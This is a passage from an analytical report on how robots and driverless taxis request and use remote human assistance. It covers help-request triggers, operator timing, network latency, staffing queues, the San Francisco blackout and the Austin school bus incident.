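A weakness of the reward is that it doesn't subtract the progress the robot would have made alone. Any progress after an intervention earns at least 6 points, compared with 1 point for progress at an ordinary step. To check whether interventions added anything, the researchers picked 40 moments at random in the simulator and replayed each one twice from closely matched conditions, once with an intervention and once without. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention (95% confidence interval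 6.5 to 9.0). The replay doesn't show whether the software picks the moments when help makes the most difference.

The main simulations used artificial operators modelled on the behaviour of real novices and experts. Among the rival triggers, a pair of timers made the robot ask for help if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. A simple rule made it ask whenever its predicted progress was below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 after help. With expert helpers, the robot explored 199 square metres under the timers, 219 under the simple rule and 232 under the full software. With novices, the figures were 190, 205 and 217. More than half of the improvement over the timers therefore came from the simple rule, although that rule still needed the two predictions.

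The researchers then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, as it explored outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order and had to check the robot's object detections while supervising it.

| Average per session | No alerts | Timer alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
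| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with the timers and 19% more than with no alerts. Participants' workload was also significantly lower than in either of the other conditions. Differences in recovery time, trust and how useful people found the alerts were not statistically significant. Participants said the alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects, so part of the benefit came from being reminded to look at the robot.

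The area explored is the most reliable of these measures. Alert success is less reliable because an alert counted as successful if progress followed before the next alert, and a trigger that sends fewer alerts leaves more time for that to happen. The result for area is strong for a study of this size and is the best evidence so far that a trigger should consider both quantities.

The study by Jiang and colleagues provides less evidence about degraded sensing. They could not distinguish types of failure in the robot's logs, so it is unclear whether the learned alerts helped when the sensors were at fault or only when the robot was in a dead end. The study covered one task at one site, and the training assumed that operators respond at once. Pausing also only delays an exploring robot, so a taxi would need a different reward that accounts for the danger of waiting in traffic and of acting on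 a wrong answer.

### People who step in unasked

An operator watching a machine has to judge the same two quantities without a trigger. Several of the same researchers had already tested how well people do this. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) showed recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels to 27 people: 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience and five experts. Each person could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see what would have followed.

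Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experts and people with moderate experience. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The more experienced groups waited until the robot was closer to being truly stuck, because they knew it sometimes freed itself. Even so, one expert thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself "if I had been more patient".

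Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot, whatever their experience. Experts used it to direct the robot away from the trouble, while others often pointed the robot the wrong way and caused detours. In one tunnel, novices and people with moderate experience sent the robot into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck.

The robot generally explored more after an expert intervened than it would have alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference on average, and some novices made things worse. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants corrected that mistake. In field missions run with and without operators, some interventions were also unnecessary or harmful.

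Confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and people with moderate experience 4.2. A system that gave more weight to confident operators would have favoured the novices.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask. This fits the alert study, where learned alerts helped the operators, most of whom were novices.

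The study can't show how much of the harm came from stepping in early, because the novices who acted early also chose worse waypoints. It included only five experts. The significance tests also appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences between groups are less certain than the tests suggest.

### Neglect benevolence

Experiments with robot swarms show that the timing of a command matters separately from its quality, because a correct command can do harm just by coming too early. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" when leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result. The concept of neglect tolerance, by contrast, rests on the assumption that a robot's performance only declines when nobody attends to it.

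In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a field in search of targets. When the operator sent a new heading, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until they moved together. If the operator sent another command before they had settled, the errors returned and the group tended to break up. This mattered because a target counted only if six robots detected it at once.

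The researchers then delayed communication by ten seconds in each direction. People gave fewer headings, 17.8 on average instead of 27.8, and the swarm held together better. But they found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9, so giving fewer headings did not make up for the delay. When the display also predicted where the robots would be, people found 18.9 targets, not significantly fewer than with no delay, while giving a third fewer commands. These results support the idea that frequent commands disrupt a swarm, but they don't show that people find more targets by waiting.

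Later work made the idea precise. Suppose a swarm is changing from one formation to another when the operator decides on a third. If the operator sends the command immediately, the swarm needs 40 seconds to reach the third formation. If the operator waits ten seconds, the swarm's current course brings it closer to that formation, and it then needs only 25 more seconds, for a total of 35. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that such cases exist for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to send the command.

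Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, gives two examples in which a later command worked better. In one, the swarm split when the command came immediately, and only four robots reached the new goal. All the robots reached it when the command came later. In the other, robots were changing formation in a room, and the best time for the command was after 20.6 seconds, while 10.0 seconds was too early. Sycara also notes that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command.

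Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that operators learned to approximate the best timing for their input to a swarm, and did better when the display showed the swarm's progress towards agreement.

Another approach is to limit how strongly a command affects the system. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that choose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. The best site lay behind traps that destroyed any robot entering them, and the operator knew about the site but not the traps. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots under a weak form of operator influence and at least 80% under a strong form.

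A taxi has no neighbours to agree with, and its software switches between separate plans, so the proofs for linear systems don't directly apply. The nearest equivalent is probably a car that has already started solving the problem itself. If it has begun to edge around the grey shape, an instruction to wait and take another route could leave it across two lanes. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before anyone replies, which suggests that an early instruction would often interrupt a recovery.

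### How trust changes the best time to ask

When a supervisor is watching and can interrupt, the best time for a robot to ask for help also depends on what the supervisor would do if it didn't ask. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot arm that collects objects from shelves. For each object, the arm can try by itself or ask its supervisor to collect it by remote control. If the arm tries, the supervisor can let it continue or interrupt and take over. The team scores 3 points if the arm succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 if the arm fails.

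The arm succeeds with 75% of the difficult objects. If the supervisor lets it try, it scores 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. But from the behaviour of 33 people, the researchers estimated that a supervisor with high trust lets the arm attempt a difficult object 94% of the time, and one with low trust only 43%. Trying is therefore worth about 1.18 points under high trust and 0.54 under low trust, so the arm should try when trust is high and ask when it is low.

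The arm can't observe trust directly, so it estimates the chance that trust is high from what has happened so far. The researchers calculated that it should ask about difficult objects when that chance is below about 0.73, and never about easy ones. Their calculation accounts for how each choice affects later trust, but counting only the points from the next attempt gives almost exactly the same threshold, so the prospect of winning back trust seems to add little.

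In a test with 18 new people, the median score was 84 with the rule that used trust and 69 with a rule that ignored trust and never asked. People also reported more trust after working with the arm that asked.

The evidence that asking itself repairs trust is weaker. In the model, a request on a difficult object has an estimated 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero. Success on a difficult object has an estimated 64% chance of doing so, with a standard error of 27 points.

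More trust is not always better, either. A supervisor who trusts the arm completely will also let it fail with a quarter of the difficult objects. The rule makes sense only where a supervisor is watching and can interrupt. A Waymo operator sees a car only after it has sent a request and can't interrupt it beforehand, so trust would mainly affect how the operator answers.

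## Delay from connections, people and queues

A machine's request for help has to cross the network and wait for a free operator, who must understand the scene, choose an answer and send it back. For the taxi behind the grey shape, the network adds well under a second. Understanding the scene can take half a minute or more, and the wait for a free operator can range from nothing to many minutes.

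### Network latency

Latency here means the time a message takes to travel one way between the car and the operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the figures that companies supplied in early 2026. A dash means it gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
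| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla supplied no figures. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take at least that long, and the company has not published how long the slowest take.

A car at 30 mph covers 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay sees the car 4 metres behind its real position, and the car travels further before the driver's correction arrives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites a much stricter limit of 50 milliseconds from the telecoms company T-Systems. Driving slowly helps, because at 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote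 control, a car covers only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work that treats remote takeovers as safe only below 10 mph or after the car has pulled over.

A stationary car covers no distance while it waits for an answer. Sending its question to one of Waymo's overseas centres instead of an American one adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Nearly all these companies leave braking and steering to the car's own software, so their cars don't rely on operators to avoid collisions. This weakens the objection from Markey's office that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. The office also acknowledges that no research has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

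Its argument about lost connections is stronger. Several companies told the office that a car will pull over by itself if it can't reach an operator in time. As the office points out, this works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without guidance, which is doubtful if its cameras are wet.

Latency also matters when the scene changes before the answer arrives. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the operator sees the road a quarter of a second late, and the instruction takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 2.5 metres in that half second. But if the operator checks the left-hand lane and then studies the rest of the scene for ten seconds before sending "pass on the left", the cyclist moves 50 metres. A faster connection would hardly reduce that distance, so the operator has to look again just before answering, and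 the car has to check the lane before it moves. An answer that identifies an object, such as "that is a bag", usually stays true for longer.

### Time to understand the scene

To answer well, an operator needs situation awareness, which means grasping what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds this up over a whole trip, but a remote operator starts from nothing with each new car. Video also conveys depth less well than being there. Mutzenich and colleagues collected times from earlier studies:

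| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Someone in the driver's seat takes back control after playing on a tablet | 5–8 s |
| A viewer watches a road video for long enough to reproduce the traffic layout | 7–20 s |
| A viewer watches for long enough to judge the other cars' relative speeds | 20 s or more |
| A remote operator understands why a vehicle stopped, when told that its plan failed | about 29 s |
| A remote operator understands why a vehicle stopped, when not told the cause | 162 s |

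The last two times come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Operators understood the scene more than five times as fast when the vehicle could report what had gone wrong, such as a planned route that proved too bumpy. The report may not account for all of the difference, because stops that the software couldn't explain were probably harder for people to understand too.

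This is a problem for machines with degraded sensing, because software that has misclassified spray as a solid object can't report the mistake, and the operator has to work it out from the video. Mutzenich and colleagues likewise expect a faster response to "sensor failure" than to "perception error".

None of these studies timed robotaxi operators at work. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including network delay. Its operators usually answer a narrow question, which should take less time than understanding a whole scene. They also check whether a car is clean or occupied, and the average may include these very easy jobs. When they suggest a path around an obstacle, they may take closer to the 26 seconds that the operator needed in the simulation of the smoking manhole.

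### How many cars one operator can serve

Jean Scholtz, one of the researchers behind those field trials, used the times in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* to judge whether one person could control several robots. An operator can serve fewer robots when each request takes longer.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per operator. If every car were driving, the operators could give each one an average of 84 seconds of attention per hour, enough to answer a 30-second question from every car every 21 minutes. A Human Progress commentary takes these figures as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves, but the figures only rule out constant remote control.

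The real request rate is unknown. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars send requests for help. Waymo argued that the number is "not material" to understanding its software's performance. The number is essential for judging whether the company has enough operators, even if Waymo is right about that.

Published estimates of the right ratio of operators to vehicles vary enormously, largely because they assume operators do different work. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates trucks that people drive remotely, and finds that one operator for every two trucks keeps the average wait below 20 minutes. *Beyond safety drivers* estimates that one operator who only advises could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless.

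The following example of a queue uses Waymo's two figures, with invented request rates and an invented handling time. Every car is driving at the start.

1. If a request takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle 120 an hour, and 70 operators can handle 8,400.
2. If each car sends one request an hour, the operators receive 3,000, which use 36% of their capacity. Nearly every car gets an operator at once.
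3. If each car sends four an hour, the operators receive 12,000, which is 3,600 more than they can handle. The backlog at first grows by 60 a minute.
4. The growth then slows, because waiting cars send no new requests. The backlog levels off when 2,100 cars are still driving, since they send exactly 8,400 requests an hour. Of the other 900, 70 are with an operator and 830 are waiting, for about six minutes each.

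The backlog starts to build at 2.8 requests per car per hour, but that threshold depends on how long each request takes to handle. If each takes a minute, the threshold halves to 1.4. If each takes 162 seconds, as in the field trials when the vehicle couldn't report a cause, it falls to about one request per car every two hours. An unusual event could easily make requests both more frequent and slower to answer.

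### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But it sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

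Two filings to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, describe what happened that day. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on the city's emergency records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
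| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
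| 17:53 | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), which describes a March 2026 city hearing in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

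The total of 1,593 stops doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an operator. Waymo says it includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. The company at first withheld the total, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, then released it three weeks later. It still hasn't published how long the stops lasted, and at the March hearing its representatives declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

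The only public waiting times come from the city. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the combined two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its records miss many more because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

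Poor mobile service may have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Soon after the event, Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their connections or rejected everything the operators suggested, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo blames the backlog of requests and doesn't mention lost connections in either of its accounts. A car without a signal looks the same from the street as a car in a long queue, so it's impossible to tell from the public evidence how much each contributed.

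Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, but the rule that made the cars ask and wait was part of their software. Waymo introduced the rule as a precaution early in its deployment, kept it as the fleet grew, and has since said it is adapting it to its current scale.

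During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor.

### Why a shared cause overwhelms the operators

In the queue example, one request per car per hour keeps an average of 25 operators busy. If the requests are independent, standard queueing theory predicts that the number of busy operators will have a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 25. Seventy is nine standard deviations above the average, so all 70 operators would almost never be busy at once. A manager who looked only at that calculation might cut staff.

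The calculation does not apply in a blackout, because the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the affected area had sent one request at the same moment. At 30 seconds per request, 70 operators would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities. At 162 seconds per request, they would have needed 32 minutes.

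Researchers had studied this problem before the outage. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses driverless taxis as an example and compares the number of operators with the size of each batch of requests. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that a remote staff sized by queueing theory could not support a whole fleet in an emergency.

On a real street, waiting cars can also make the queue longer. In the worked example, a waiting car sends no new requests, which limits the backlog. But a car waiting at a junction can block the cars behind it, and some of them may then ask for help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately.

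Much of the work was probably repetitive too, because operators had to confirm for one car after another that a signal was dark, even though the same power cut had caused all the outages.

### What could shorten the wait

Telling the whole fleet about the power cut is the remedy that best fits the San Francisco outage. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. It has also added an alert for staff when such requests suddenly increase. One message can replace hundreds of answers, but it contains no information about whether the driver approaching a car from the right will stop. If the message is wrong, every car in the region gets the same wrong information.

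This remedy also works only for causes the company has anticipated. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after fireworks in the Presidio on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Traffic seems to have started that jam, not a shortage of operators, but it was another shared cause that stopped many cars at once, and a blackout marker would not have helped.

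Prioritizing urgent requests can reduce the harm from a queue without shortening it. If one request in twenty comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or a junction, those requests take up only about a twentieth of the operators' time, and operators could answer them almost immediately. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) have a fleet manager rank the requests while each remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time. They cite the argument that nobody can do both jobs at once, because understanding a single scene takes too much attention. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a kind of triage system. Triage requires information about which cars are in the way, which the cars' own software may not have. That information often comes from dispatchers, so a hotline that leaves them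 on hold also makes it harder to rank requests correctly.

A default action after a time limit would stop cars from waiting indefinitely. The right limit depends on how useful the answer would be. In the earlier rain example, advice was worth waiting just over three minutes for when the chance of a real obstacle was 20%, but only 12 seconds when the chance was 1%. If a car calculates that a signal is almost certainly dark, its situation is closer to the second case, and it shouldn't request advice when the reported queue is six minutes long.

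A car that accounts only for its own wait will still request help too often, because each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. In the overloaded example, one 30-second request at the front delays 830 cars by 0.43 seconds each, or about six minutes in total.

The default action matters as much as the time limit. At a dark signal, the car can treat the intersection as a four-way stop. The taxi behind the grey shape can't safely drive on just because nobody has answered, so its default should be to back away or find a safer place to stop, if it can see well enough. Aurora's trucks use this kind of default when they pull off the freeway. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits should affect how engineers classify it. If it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE International's scale, where a person must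 be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must reach safety by itself.

Hiring more operators is the simplest remedy and the most expensive. Answering 829 simultaneous 30-second questions within a minute would take about 415 operators, nearly six times as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide, but only 25 of them would be busy on an ordinary day in the example. Staff on call would cost less, and centres in several countries can share the load. An overseas operator who is free now can answer much sooner than a local one who will be free in a minute, despite the extra latency. But Waymo reserves its most complex tasks, such as dealing with police and arranging towing, for a specialist team in the United States, so its other operators can't relieve a shortage on that team.

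A company can also reduce the number of cars instead of adding people. Zoox tells Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if needed, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars works best when done early. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Its representatives later explained that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Hundreds of cars may still have been on the streets at the time of the suspension, and each had to park or return to a depot through the same dark junctions. The city's reports of blocked streets peaked in the two hours after the suspension.

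## Wrong advice and whether the machine can catch it

An operator can answer within seconds and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after an operator gave a wrong answer to the car's query about the bus. Investigators had video from cameras on the bus.

### The Austin school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends safety improvements, but it cannot regulate. Its preliminary account of the case is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

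At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were strobing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding stop signs on its side. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait. Events then ran as follows:

1. The Waymo car, with nobody on board, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
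2. While it stood there, three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
4. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. The weather was clear and the road dry, so this was perceptual uncertainty without any obvious cause of degraded sensing.

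Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, but for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo traces the problem to August 2025 software that changed how its cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly treat itself as blocking the road and move off to clear it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident. In January, by contrast, the car stayed where it was until the operator answered.

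The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). It is unclear how many of the later violations followed an operator's answer, so we can't tell from the January case how common such errors are.

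### What investigators have not established

The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the cause before then. The investigation now also includes a bus that a Waymo car passed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

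The preliminary account doesn't explain why the operator answered "No". It omits what was on the operator's screen, how long the operator looked at it, the car's confidence level before it requested help, and whether the car's software checked the answer before acting on it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated video because of a slow connection, but neither seems likely. Waymo allows only its operators in the Philippines to work without an American licence, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't explain the operator's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

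### What could have misled the operator

One possible explanation is the wording of the question, which asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An operator might answer "No" after mistaking the bus for a city bus, or because the lights did not seem to be on, and the car can't distinguish the two. "No" is also the answer that lets the car proceed. If the car had asked whether the bus had switched off its lights and folded its stop arms, a "No" from an unsure operator would have kept it waiting. The NTSB quotes the wording, but the idea that it confused the operator is conjecture.

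The operator may also have had a poor view. The first three cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so someone glancing quickly might miss them. The Waymo car was facing east soon after sunrise, which could have put glare on its cameras. The NTSB's account gives the vehicles' positions, the strobing lights and the time of day, but doesn't mention a blocked view or glare. Rewinding the video would have helped with the passing cars and the strobing lights.

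Four other drivers set a bad example by passing the bus before the operator answered. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to ask, but the NTSB describes the same events without making that connection. People on the spot could presumably see whether the signals were on, but drivers also copy each other, so four of them passing is weaker evidence that the signals were off than it seems. The driver behind the Waymo car, for example, may have copied it.

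Time pressure is the most speculative explanation. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures its operators' performance by "correctness and handling time", which gives them some reason to hurry. But Waymo also suspends an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which is a good reason to be careful. There is no evidence that this operator rushed.

Errors like this are hard to count. Koopman points out that most reports about school buses come from Austin because buses there have cameras that catch drivers who pass them. Elsewhere, somebody has to notice the car and report it. An operator could give the same wrong answer in another city without anyone outside the company finding out.

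### What the companies promised

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concludes that all seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin case casts doubt on the claim. Most of the companies' letters do make this claim. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo that its system can refuse "any guidance it deems unsafe". Nuro, another robotaxi developer, wrote that its software is designed to override risky input. Tesla's letter is less explicit, describing limits on what operators can do without promising that the car will reject bad advice.

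The office also asks why the car followed the advice. Part of the answer may be what the software counts as unsafe. The companies' examples of rejected advice mostly involve obstacles in the car's path, such as the cyclist in Waymo's example or the object in front of the car in Motional's. The software can check a path by looking for anything in the way, and in Austin the lane past the bus may well have been empty. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo stressed that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing buses.

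Drivers have to stop for a school bus even when the road looks clear, because a child may step out when it is too late to brake. In an earlier Austin case that Claims Journal describes, a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. A check limited to obstacles could approve passing the bus and miss the danger the law is meant to prevent.

The Austin case shows that the promise, as most readers would understand it, is too strong, but one failure doesn't make the checks useless. When the software rejects an answer, there is no incident for the NTSB to investigate, and none of the companies told Markey how many answers their software rejects.

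### Why a false answer is hard to refute

There is also a more general reason to doubt the promise:

1. A machine asks about a fact because its own evidence does not settle it.
2. To refute a false answer, the machine needs strong evidence that the answer is wrong.
3. If it had such evidence, it would already have settled the fact and would not have asked.
4. So a machine that asks about a fact usually can't refute a false answer.

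Zoox's phrase "conflicts with reality" obscures this problem. The car has information about reality only from its sensors, maps and messages, and it requests advice when that information is inconclusive.

The first premise has exceptions. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and may then have enough evidence to reject a false answer. The argument also leaves open the possibility that a car could resist bad advice without proving it wrong, by staying put if the answer leaves too much doubt.

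Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 70% and the operator is right 95% of the time. Over a thousand such stops, the signals are active 700 times, and the operator wrongly answers "No" in 35 of those cases. In the other 300, the operator correctly answers "No" 285 times. Since 35 of the 320 "No" answers are wrong, the car should still put the chance of active signals at about 11% after hearing "No".

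Whether 11% is low enough depends on the stakes. If passing a loading bus is a hundred times as bad as waiting, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1%, so at 11% it should wait. A car that adopts the operator's answer treats 11% as zero and drives past 35 loading buses in every thousand stops.

With these numbers, the car should wait after either answer, so it shouldn't have asked. A single "No" would justify proceeding only if the operator were correct about 99.6% of the time.

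### Ways to resist a wrong answer

Keeping its own estimate is the car's simplest defence, but the 11% depends on how good the operator is at this kind of question. Here is how the chance changes with the operator's accuracy and with a second opinion:

| What the car hears | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| "No" from an operator who is right 95% of the time | 11% |
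| "No" from an operator who is right 80% of the time | 37% |
| "No" from two operators, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors | 0.6% |
| "No" from the same two, if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 6% |
| "No" from one and "Yes" from the other | 70% |

A second operator helps a lot if the two make independent errors, since two answers of "No" then bring the chance below 1%. But both would probably watch the same video and read the same question. If that makes the second operator repeat half of the first one's mistakes, the chance is still 6% and the car should wait. The second operator should at least get a different question and shouldn't see the first answer. Asking twice also takes more of the operators' time, so it makes most sense when a wrong answer would let a car do something dangerous.

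The car could also compare the answer with other things it perceives, such as children waiting at the kerb. But if it already used the children to reach the 70%, it needs new information. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. The same data could confirm that a vehicle is a school bus, though not that its lights are on.

The car's own cameras can also provide new information while the operator is thinking. If the passing cars stop blocking the view and the car's estimate rises from 70% to 95%, a "No" from the operator who is right 95% of the time lowers it only to 50%. To benefit, the software has to combine the answer with its latest estimate, not the one it had when it asked.

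Waiting would have been the best defence against wrong advice in Austin. A school bus usually finishes loading within a minute or two, then folds its stop arms and drives away, after which no advice is needed. Waiting would help the taxi behind the grey shape much less, because a lump of concrete would still be blocking it.

When a Waymo car detects a collision, it requests confirmation from an operator, but Waymo explains in its letter that the car is designed to pull over with or without a reply. A wrong or late answer therefore does little harm.

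A car can't always wait when it is unsure about a bus. The bus may have broken down with its lights flashing, or the software may have misclassified a parked yellow lorry as a bus. The longer the vehicle stands there, the less likely it is to be loading children and the more traffic builds up behind the car. A sensible design might wait longer than a bus normally takes to load before requesting human advice. Its engineers would have to be careful about how much weight the software gives to holding up traffic, because the fault behind the 2025 recall came from cars that moved too readily to get out of the way.

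### When the operator is driving

All these defences require software that can ignore the operator. When an operator drives the car remotely, a mistake can go straight to the steering and brakes. Besides Tesla's low speed limit for remote drivers, its letter lists a limit on acceleration and checks of the connection and the car's condition before the car accepts commands.

These conditions mostly limit the damage. A car at 10 miles per hour has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30, and can stop within a couple of metres. But a good connection and a car with no faults do not prevent an operator from steering into a post that the cameras don't show clearly. The letter does not mention a separate check for obstacles.

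Markey asked each company to describe every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. The answers give little idea of how often this happens:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Motional | It has had none |
| Nuro | It has had no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
| Waymo, May Mobility | The details are confidential |
| Zoox | Its public crash reports would mention any role its operators played |
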